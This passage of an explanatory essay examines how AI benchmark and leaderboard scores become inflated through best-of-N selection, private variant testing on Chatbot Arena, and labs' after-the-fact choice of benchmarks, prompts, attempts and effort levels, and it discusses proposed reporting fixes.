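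Wang measured how much noise models share by comparing many pairs of models on many benchmarks. For models of similar ability, the variance of the difference between two scores was usually about the same as the variance of one score. If the scores were independent, the variance of the difference would be twice as large, so the correlation must be about one half. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also predicts that scores on shared questions will be positively correlated, even for unrelated models.

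If the noise in any two variants' scores has a correlation of ρ (rho), only the noise they don't share affects which one wins, and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). In the example, where σ is 2.05, a ρ of 0.5 makes this 1.45. The winner's lead then drops from 3.5 to 2.7 points, and the inflation drops from 2.8 to 1.8.

Variants built from the same checkpoint may share even more noise, but they differ less in ability. If τ is 0.3 points instead of 1 in the last calculation, the winner still leads by 2.3 points, and all but 0.1 points of that lead is luck.

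Some data noise differs between variants. One variant may happen to suit these 500 questions better than the others without being better at the task in general. Running the same questions again averages out the prediction noise but leaves this advantage in place. The advantage may be small for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that, on SWE-bench Verified, the data noise in the difference between them was about a sixth of the prediction noise, so repeated runs would have removed most of the luck in that comparison.

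Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with the typical noise they observed, a researcher needs 9 runs of each agent to reliably detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Many of the true differences in the ten-variant example are about 1 point or less.

The risk of fitting the question set grows when engineers use the results to design the next variant. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes candidate prompts, scores them on benchmark questions and refines the best ones. The same questions are then used both to shape the prompt and to measure it. A prompt might come to exploit a quirk in the questions' wording. The lab would get the same high score every time it reran those questions, and would discover the problem only by testing the prompt on new ones.

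### Inflation in real tests

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far winning scores exceed later ones. They used two search methods to find the best prompt for eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on math and law questions from a multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro. Across the four combinations of subject and method, the winning prompt's score averaged between 1.0 and 3.1 points above their reference score.

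They treat this gap as a sign that the winning score is optimistic, but not all of it is inflation. They compare the winner with the expected score from choosing among the shortlisted prompts with almost equal probabilities, so the gap is close to the winner's whole lead over the average. They also repeatedly chose the best prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half, which gives a rough estimate of how much of the lead is inflation. For math with random search, about 2.3 points of the 3.1-point lead remained on the other half. For law with a search tool called DSPy, only 0.1 points of the 1.0-point lead remained.

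The part of the lead that disappeared was between 0.7 and 0.9 points in all four combinations, although the leads differed by a factor of three. The true inflation may be slightly smaller, because a choice based on half the questions is less accurate than one based on all of them.

Public leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale, because the top entry is the best of all the models listed. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half, 200 times. Each time, they picked the top model on one half and scored it on the other. The two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks. A test with half the tasks is noisier, so the error on the full benchmarks should be about 1.7 points.

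They also estimated the inflation on each full leaderboard by resampling its tasks many times and measuring how far the winner of each resample exceeded its ordinary score. The estimates ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 on one with 50. On SWE-bench Verified, where two entries shared the lead with 79.2% in February 2026, the estimate was 0.90 points. In simulations resembling that leaderboard, with known true scores, the winner's score was on average 1.41 points too high.

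This inflation of 0.9 points is smaller than in the ten-variant example, even though the leaderboard had 173 entries, because most of them were too far behind to win by luck. Xu and colleagues placed only 13 in the leading group. But the inflation is still large compared with the usual margin between successive records. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

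Scores on this benchmark have since risen close to the maximum. On September 1, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard with 97.0%, followed by two models with 96.4% and 96.2%. At 97%, the standard error for 500 tasks is only about 0.8 points, which leaves less room for inflation. The gap between first and third place is no larger than one standard error.

### What the lab publishes afterwards

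How misleading the published number is also depends on what the lab does after picking a winner. In the ten-variant example, the simplest option is to release the winner and publish its winning score of 73.5%, even though the model's true score is about 70.7%.

Alternatively, the lab can test the winner again on new questions and publish only the second score, which will be about 70.7% on average. Noise in the retest may still make that score 2 points too high or too low in any one case, but it has no upward bias. This works only if the lab publishes the second score whatever it is. If the lab repeats the test whenever the result is disappointing, or switches to the runner-up, it is selecting by score again, which brings back the inflation.

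The lab could also publish the winner's 73.5% but release a different variant, perhaps because it is cheaper to run. If the released variant is an ordinary one with a true score of about 70%, the published number is about 3.5 points too high. Retesting the winner would not solve this, because even the winner's true score is 0.7 points higher than the released variant's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one available to the public. The next section covers that case, including the paper's simulations of private testing.

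A lab that cannot run a fresh test could adjust the winning score. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends combining each estimate with a prior expectation. In this model, that means moving the winner's score towards the average until only the real share of its lead remains. The lab has all ten scores and can estimate τ by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the scores, although ten scores give only a rough answer. Outsiders see one score and usually do not know N. The section on adjusting published scores addresses this problem.

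The same arithmetic applies when lower scores are better. A lab that tests its model repeatedly for harmful behavior and publishes the lowest score will make the model look safer than it is, as the section on safety results explains.

### Products that try several times

Taking the best of several attempts is legitimate when the product does the same. A coding tool might write five solutions to each problem, test them and return one that works. Its score should reflect all five attempts, because customers benefit from them every time they use the tool.

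Researchers measure best-of-several performance with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times.

The gain from 34.4% to 52.9% is far larger than the 2 points or so that a lab could typically gain by publishing the best of ten complete runs. A complete run mixes lucky and unlucky answers, which mostly cancel out over 500 tasks, while pass@5 takes the best attempt at each task separately. Customers will get the larger gain if the product can identify the right attempt, which software tests sometimes make possible. For a legal question, there may be nothing to check the answers against, and pass@5 would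 then overstate what the customer gets.

Products can also combine several answers, for example by taking a majority vote. Wang notes that averaging the scores of repeated answers reduces noise in a measurement without changing the expected score, while voting and verification do change the expected score. Taking a majority vote among ten of a model's answers in effect creates a different system from the same model answering once, so the score of one does not apply to the other.

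Reliability matters to anyone who will use only the first answer. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) tested an AI system that searches a company's documents in repeated runs, and found a substantial difference between the share of queries the system got right at least once and the share it got right every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best single-run score of 0.80, but the Qwen model's results varied too much for its best run to be reproducible. OpenAI published two SRE-Bench scores for Astra, and only the lower one, for a single attempt, applies to a customer who can try only once.

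## Incubation: private model variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of incubation in AI testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to the company Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Labs can enter unreleased variants under code names, see how each scores, and then decide which to release.

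### How votes become a ranking

Arena calls each comparison a battle. It can't rank models simply by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. Instead it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also works for chess players and sports teams. The method gives each model i a strength β_i, and the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j is

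P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and Arena converts them to a more readable scale:

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

On this scale, a model 10 points ahead of another should win about 51% of their battles. A 50-point lead corresponds to 57%, and a 100-point lead to 64%.

A score becomes less noisy as votes accumulate. For evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues put the standard error at about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Unlike variants tested on the same benchmark questions, Arena variants each get their own voters and mostly their own prompts, so nearly all the noise can affect which one wins.

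The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a single number describes how a model does against every opponent. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), this assumption can give the wrong odds when two related versions of a model are compared. Private variants are usually related in this way, so small gaps between their scores need extra caution.

### Counting the private variants

Arena removes private battles from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues could not measure private testing from the 2 million battles they had assembled, which covered 243 public models from 42 providers. Between January and March 2025, they therefore ran a script that collected 5,864 battles from the live site and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the rankings.

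"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. It attributes another 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and lists 14 whose developers could not be identified. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

These counts are approximate, because models can be wrong about their own origin. Several of Arena's own experimental systems answered that OpenAI had trained them. The evidence also varies by variant. One of Meta's, code-named "kronus", identified itself 73 times, while seven called "unicorn-engine" did so only 18 times between them. And because the sample covered the weeks before a Meta release, other labs may appear to test fewer variants than they usually do. But in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena, then called LMArena, disputed several of the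 paper's numbers and not this one.

Weaker evidence suggests that the practice is older. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and a different Google model took the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues think a lab is unlikely to lead twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how many variants there were.

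In their abstract for the NeurIPS AI conference, Singh and colleagues describe a provider that tested 27 private variants and then made one model public, which ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Unlike the closed funds that Evans traced, the other variants have no public record of their scores, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the published score was luck.

### Entering the same model twice

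Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves to see how much a second attempt helps. They have a stake in the result, since eight of the thirteen authors work at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of their models, Aya Expanse, seemed to be getting fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

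"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test from March 2025 in which Aya-Vision-8B was entered twice under different names, without Arena being told that the two entries were identical. One scored 1052, with a margin of error of 21 to 22 points, and the other scored 1069, with a margin of 19 to 23. Four other models scored between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the margins overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points for each score and about 15 for the gap, and two identical entries would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The four models in between may not have meant much either, because Arena's ranking treats models with overlapping intervals as hard to separate.

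But a lab can benefit from noise when it can keep the higher of two scores. With a standard error of 11 points on each score, the better of two identical entries should score about 6 points too high on average. The experiment confirms that labs have this opportunity, but one pair of scores is too little to measure how much a lab gains from it. The calculated 6 points is a better estimate than the observed 17-point gap.

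The second experiment used two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. They scored 1059, with a margin of 18 to 23 points, and 1097, with a margin of 25 to 29. Nine models had scores in between. Although these margins overlap too, the 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

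Part of this gap is therefore probably real. However, Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those the models obtained. If they picked these two from several scores, that selection makes the gap somewhat too large.

### The dispute over the simulated gain

For larger numbers of variants, the evidence comes from simulations. The revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. These results cannot both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants cannot lower the expected best score.

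The 50-point figure is more credible. It fits the appendix's formula if the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, a value the appendix uses in an example. A gain of 100 points from only ten variants would need a standard deviation of about 65. Neither figure appears in the NeurIPS abstract or in the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues.

Arena objected to an earlier version of the simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note accompanying Arena's reply, points out that this version simulated no votes. It drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that width determined the result. The revised simulation generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, but its result still depends mainly on how different the researchers assume the variants are.

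Arena ran a simulation, based on real voting data, in which all the variants were identical. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the best score was about 11 points too high. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case in their appendix, but they use an approximation that overstates the maximum of 50 draws. With the exact value, their method gives about 14 points, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck raises the best score.

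Singh and colleagues count the winner's whole lead as bias, including the part due to real differences in ability between the variants. Arena replies that choosing the better variant is not a problem and that only random error is. The formulas from the discussion of best-of-N selection can separate the real part of the lead from the lucky part. The next table applies them to 27 variants, using the standard errors given earlier. The results, in Arena points, are illustrations, not estimates for Meta.

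| Standard deviation of true scores | Votes per variant | Winner's lead over the average | Real part | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 1,000 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 0 (identical variants) | 3,000 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 46 | 35 | 11 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

Arena is right that the larger simulated gains are not all bias, and the biggest leads in the table are not the most inflated. When true scores vary by 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, about nine tenths of the lead is real.

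But the inflation can exceed Arena's figure of 11 points. Arena's rules require only about 1,000 votes for a score to count as stable, although Arena usually collects more, and the margins of error in the Aya-Vision-8B experiment correspond to roughly that number. With 1,000 votes and similar variants, the inflation is around 20 points. That would change a model's chance of winning a battle by only 3 percentage points, but in the Aya experiment a smaller gap contained four other models.

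Arena also argues that the inflation disappears as new users vote. The lab didn't use these votes to choose the model, so they are a fresh test. If Arena combines them with the old votes, the remaining inflation is proportional to the share of votes cast before the release, just as backfill bias depends on the share of backfilled months. A model rated 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes would still be 6.6 points too high after 2,000 new votes, and 1 point too high after 30,000 new votes.

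The inflation fades, but it is largest when the model is released, which is also when a lab is most likely to advertise the score. Investors in the incubated funds that Evans studied also bought in at launch.

### Better at winning votes

In its reply, Arena wrote, "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." If a lab tests several variants and releases the one voters really prefer, the lab learns something and its users get a better product. The part of that variant's lead that reflects a real preference is not an error in the score.

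Testing several variants privately and publishing only the best can mislead people who use Chatbot Arena to compare labs, even when the leaderboard ranks the published models correctly. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, in which the weaker family had several private attempts and the stronger one had a single public entry. The weaker family ranked higher. Even if its chosen variant was truly better than the stronger family's only entry, that would not show that its lab generally builds better models, since the other lab might have had an even better variant that it never entered.

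How unfair this is depends on who can test in private. Arena says that any provider can enter as many variants as the system has room for, and that it published this policy in March 2024. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs, and report that they learned of private testing only when they contacted Arena about something else in November 2024. Both accounts can be true, since the rules may have been open to everyone while few labs outside the largest companies knew how useful they were.

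Private testing also gives a lab data. When Cohere had three variants on the site instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts help predict new ones because many users ask the same things. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of such data to see what a lab could gain from it. They tested each version on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with another AI model judging the ArenaHard answers.

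| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard against a Llama model | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve general knowledge. Arena fairly objects that ArenaHard involves no human voters, so the result does not show how much a model's actual Arena score would rise. But ArenaHard rankings correlate closely with Arena's, so some improvement on the live site seems likely.

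An advantage of this kind would not shrink with more votes, because the new voters ask similar questions and have similar tastes. It is real on Arena but may not exist elsewhere, and only a different test would show that.

### Public models that stop getting votes

Singh and colleagues also report that Arena's software listed 47 of the 243 public models as retired. But 205 models averaged ten or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025, and Singh and colleagues describe these as silently withdrawn. The two counts add up to 252, so at least nine models must be in both groups. Arena therefore withdrew between 158 and 196 models without listing them as retired.

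A withdrawn model's record is frozen, whereas a failed fund's disappears from the database. Freezing can distort scores because the Bradley-Terry model compares models that were never paired through the opponents they share, which works only if voters keep asking for the same kinds of thing. But the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but stopped getting battles in 2023 would therefore have too low a score.

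Singh and colleagues simulated a ranking of four models, changing the mix of tasks and withdrawing one model halfway through. This changed the final order of all four. They had given the models very uneven abilities, with one beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation therefore shows that withdrawals can distort a ranking, but not how much they distorted Chatbot Arena's.

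The withdrawals affected 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models. The difference is modest, and older models of every kind had mostly stopped getting votes.

Arena promised in its reply to mark retired models clearly, and it now keeps a public list of them. In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began giving more weight to battles between models that appear less often. The reweighting compensates for unequal vote counts, but it cannot show how a retired model would have handled prompts that users started writing after its retirement.

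### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the model's high Arena score came from a version that people could not download, which Meta had entered as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena said that this version was customized to optimize for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. It added that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

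Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could judge them, added the downloadable version to the site, and changed its rules.

Arena's later arguments about private testing do not help in this case. New votes for the experimental version would have made its score more accurate, but it would still have been the score of a model that users could not get. And finding the variant that voters like best benefits users only if the lab releases it. An investment company would do something similar if it opened one fund to the public and advertised the record of another.

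### What Arena requires now

In its 2025 reply, Arena proposed to label a score "provisional" if the lab had tested more than ten variants at the same time, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. Under the rule it introduced on September 18, 2025, any model that a lab tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until it has received "enough fresh votes". Arena does not say how many votes are enough.

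The newest version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, in force in late October 2026, also addresses the Maverick problem. A lab that wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make the model available worldwide within two weeks. If the two versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

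Under the policy, once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Arena tests an unreleased model until its score is stable or the lab withdraws the model, and gives the results only to the lab. Labs may test several variants this way. The previous version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, had the same rules on these points. Neither version requires anyone to publish the scores of variants that the lab did not release.

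The tag warns readers about luck in the early votes, but removing the tag does not remove those votes, and Arena's policy does not state that it stops counting them. Arena can exclude early votes. On July 12, 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, without giving a reason in the changelog. If Arena scored every privately tested model using only votes cast on or after its release date, it would remove the inflation at once instead of letting later votes dilute it. This would be equivalent to Jorion and Schwarz's listing-date rule for hedge funds.

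Arena has a commercial interest in its relations with labs. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paid service that Arena launched in September 2025 to give AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of model performance. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put Arena's annualized revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million. Labs that pay for these analyses might not welcome a rule that revealed their failed variants. But private testing began before the paid service, so revenue from the service cannot explain why Arena first allowed private testing.

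Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a lab can test at once, for example to three. The current policy does neither. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked only for a footnote on each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores. Readers who see the "preliminary" tag today can tell that the lab tested the model in private, but not whether it was the only candidate or the best of 27.

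## Backfill: benchmarks, prompts and settings chosen after the scores are known

A lab can choose which of its models to enter on Chatbot Arena. In its own announcement, it can also choose among a single model's results. It decides which benchmarks to show, which prompts and settings to use, and which competitors' scores to include.

A published score is like a hedge fund's backfilled return if the lab would have left it out, or measured it differently, had it been worse. Such a score can be accurate and still mislead, because readers take it as typical of the results the lab could have shown.

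Readers rarely know when a lab decided to publish a result, but the lab's previous announcement offers a clue. If a benchmark appeared there, people may notice if the next announcement omits it, so the lab is under some pressure to report the new score, good or bad. Such a score resembles a return that a fund earned after its listing date. A score on a benchmark that appears for the first time is more like a backfilled return, because the lab could have left it out without anyone noticing.

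### Benchmarks that come and go

A fresh test removes the luck from a winning score, but it does less to correct a biased choice of benchmarks. In a hypothetical example, two labs have models that are equally good on average across all the benchmarks anyone might use. On any one benchmark, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 3 points because of noise and the models' different strengths. If one lab runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the 10 on which its model compares best, its model will lead by about 2.3 points on average in the published table.

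If two thirds of the variance comes from real differences in strengths, a retest on the same 10 benchmarks would still show a lead of about 1.5 points. On 10 new benchmarks picked at random, the expected lead would be zero. To correct the table, a reader needs the results the lab left out, not just repeats of the published ones.

Models seem to have different strengths. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that some of Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, than their general ability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies have different priorities. A table of coding tests would therefore favor Anthropic and one of image tests would favor Google, even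 if both labs ran every test fairly.

The set of benchmarks a lab reports also changes from one model to the next. Desai and colleagues compiled lists of benchmarks reported with recent commercial models, including three from OpenAI:

| Model | Release | Benchmarks listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | MMLU, BBQ accuracy |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | MMLU |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | MMLU-Pro |

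These lists are much shorter than the labs' own tables and seem to include only benchmarks relevant to the study, so a missing entry does not prove that OpenAI dropped a test. The change from MMLU to the harder MMLU-Pro looks like a response to saturation, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for MMLU to separate them.

The disappearance of BBQ, the test of social bias, is harder to explain. A newer, more capable model would probably have done well on it, since BBQ accuracy tends to rise with reasoning ability, though a poor score is possible. OpenAI may have considered the test too easy or stopped trusting it.

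Desai and colleagues list two safety tests for Grok 4.1, a November 2025 model from xAI, another large AI company. One measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the other, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They list no safety tests for Grok 4.20 Beta, from three months later, though the beta may simply have come with less documentation.

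If the benchmark is public and the new model is available, outsiders can investigate a case like this by running the dropped test on the new model, its predecessor and its main competitors. If all of them score near the maximum, saturation is a plausible reason for dropping the test. If the new model does worse than its predecessor, the lab may have dropped the test to hide that result. Desai and colleagues have published all their test results, so such a check could start from those.

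A lab may also drop a benchmark because it is faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in its internal evaluations and gave two tasks as examples of unreliable grading. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to look for faults in 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged both of OpenAI's examples without seeing the company's explanation, so the faults were probably real.

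The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks it examined. The share was 14.1% for coding tests and 42.2% for safety tests. These figures may be too high. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's findings on three benchmarks with lists of faults that other people had compiled. Only about half to 70% of the findings matched a listed fault at least partly, though the lists may have been incomplete.

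But even half as many faults would give a lab a defensible reason to drop almost any benchmark. If labs look for faults mainly in the tests on which they do badly, the remaining results will be too favorable even if each decision to drop a test can be justified. To rule this out, a reader would need to know whether the lab examined the tests it did well on just as closely.

### Do models do better on the benchmarks labs report?

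Ho and colleagues looked for an overall effect of this kind. Few models have taken all the same tests, so they first placed models and benchmarks on a common scale. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

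The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its α to 1 fixes both. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09, and GPT-5 at high effort 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Next, they compared benchmarks that at least one of eight large labs had reported with benchmarks that none of them had. The unreported ones tended to be newer and harder, so they limited the comparison to benchmarks created since 2024, 9 reported and 10 unreported. They estimated every model's capability from each group separately, using one shared benchmark to align the two scales, and repeated the comparison with different shared benchmarks.

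Capability estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, equal to two to three months of progress. On a benchmark with an α of 1, that difference would raise a score from 50% to 53%. It was not statistically significant. When Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random, 10% to 37% of the divisions produced a gap at least as large, depending on the shared benchmark.

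This is evidence against a very large effect, but 19 benchmarks are too few for a precise estimate. The results imply a standard error of roughly 0.1 units or more, so the true difference could also be 0.3 units, about half a year of progress. Even 0.12 units could matter, because the ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other. If one lab gained 0.12 units from its choice of benchmarks and the others gained nothing, it could overtake several of them.

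The test would also miss the kind of selection in the invented example, because a benchmark counts as reported if any of the eight labs has ever reported it, for any model. If Anthropic reports a coding benchmark that suits its models and Google reports an image benchmark that suits its own, both benchmarks go into the same group and the two advantages largely cancel out.

An advantage that all models share would also disappear, because the formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty. If every lab trained for a benchmark and every model's score rose by the same amount on the formula's scale, the benchmark would appear easier and the models' estimated capabilities would stay the same.

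The choice of data also removes some selection. Epoch AI, the research group that led the study, ran some of the tests itself, so those scores would not reflect a favorable prompt a lab had used in its own tests. The study also left out systems designed for one benchmark, such as the many agents built for SWE-bench Verified. But when a model had scores at different settings, the study kept the highest, so both groups of benchmarks already contain some selection by setting.

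Google DeepMind, one of the eight labs, paid for the study, and two of the five authors work there. They disclose this and have published their code.

### Prompts

A benchmark score also depends on how the tester words the instructions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen studied this with embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so computers can find passages with similar meanings. Many of these models accept a short instruction describing the task. MTEB, a popular benchmark for them, uses one instruction per task, and developers can supply their own.

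*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six small embedding models on 11 tasks, using about 40 plausible instructions per task. Three language models wrote the instructions, and the researchers removed near-duplicates before testing. For most of the embedding models, the scores published on MTEB tended to be above the median score from these alternative instructions.

The standard deviation of a model's scores across the instructions was typically 2 to 6% of its average score, though it reached 30 to 45% for a few combinations of model and task. If a model averages 70 points and its scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation in the typical range would put the best of 40 instructions about 3 to 9 points above the average. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen report gains of up to 10 percentage points from trying different instructions.

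They also simulated the effect on rankings. With the default instructions, bge-large came fifth out of six. When they gave it its best instruction for each task and left the others with their defaults, it rose to third. When they also gave its competitors their worst instructions, it came first. Every other model they tried this with also came first, including the one that had been last.

The more extreme result could not happen on a public leaderboard, where developers choose instructions only for their own models. But a lab that tests competing models for its own release table controls the instructions for all of them. It could put competitors at a disadvantage without deliberately choosing bad instructions, by spending weeks improving the instructions for its own model and then using the same ones, or standard ones, for the others.

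Desai and colleagues asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small chat model, to classify online comments. Almost none of its answers were in a form that the scoring software could use, but nearly all were when the prompt included an instruction to reply only "True" or "False". A developer would quickly notice and fix this problem with its own model, but might mistake it for a lack of ability in a competitor's.

Default prompts can also make a model look worse than it is. On several tasks, including tweet sentiment classification, the published scores of bge-large and two smaller models in the same family were well below the scores that most of the alternative instructions produced. A lab that looks for a better prompt in a case like this is correcting an error. If it publishes the prompt, customers can use it and get much of the benefit. The score is then a fair guide to the model, but comparing it with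 the score of a competing model whose developer did not search as hard is still misleading.

All six models were small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen cite earlier studies of text-generating models, including a 2024 paper by Mizrahi and colleagues that called for testing each model with several prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that the winning prompts for text-generating models led by 1.0 to 3.1 points. Those leads are smaller than the largest gains for embedding models, but still enough to change the order of closely matched models.

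### Attempts and effort levels

A lab can also decide how many attempts to count after it has seen the results. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. It will score 55% with one attempt and about 80% with four. If a competitor scores 60% with one attempt, the model's lab can publish a table in which its model trails by 5 points or one in which it leads by 20. Both scores for its model are correct, and a footnote can state the number of attempts. But the second comparison is fair only if the competitor also gets four attempts.

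A fixed rule avoids this problem. For the study by Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI ran five benchmarks itself and gave every model one attempt at each question.

Labs can make a similar choice among effort levels. OpenAI's release table for GPT-6 Astra reports the highest score the model got at any effort level. Some of the gain from taking the highest score is real, since a model may need more time for one kind of question than for another. But if several levels work about equally well, the highest score is partly luck.

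Suppose three effort levels are equally good, with a true score of 70%, and the noise in their scores has a correlation of one half. By the formulas for best-of-N selection, the highest of the three scores would be about 1.2 points too high on a test with 500 questions. On a test with 60 questions, like one of OpenAI's biology tests, it would be about 3.5 points too high. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for Astra, but they suggest that this way of reporting does little harm on large tests and can matter on small ones.

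### Different models for different benchmarks

A lab could go further and use a different version of its model for each benchmark. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

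LeCun was leaving to start his own company, and he criticized Meta's AI work more broadly in the same interview. But his account fits what happened on Chatbot Arena, where Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that people could not download. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) treat his remark as an admission that Meta manipulated the results to exaggerate the model's abilities. How much this raised the scores is unclear.

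A hypothetical lab has three variants that are equally good overall but have different strengths, so their scores on any one benchmark have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the lab publishes the best of the three scores for each benchmark, the scores in its table will be too high by an average of 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 points.

Adding more benchmarks would not reduce this bias, because each new row would have the same expected error. A customer can use only the variant that the lab releases, and no single variant can match the whole column, though some of the scores may hold up when someone retests the variants that achieved them.

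### Scores for competing models

The scores a release table gives for other companies' models can also mislead. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined the technical reports for 40 open-weight language models, randomly sampled from the 64 that met his criteria. The developers had copied at least some of their competitors' scores from other reports in 22 of the 40 reports, and had rerun the competing models with the same setup they used for their own in 8. Only 8 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

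Two AI models extracted this information, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on these questions. Software checked that the passages the models quoted were in the reports, but no human has yet checked the models' readings. The sample contains no proprietary models, so the proportions may differ for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

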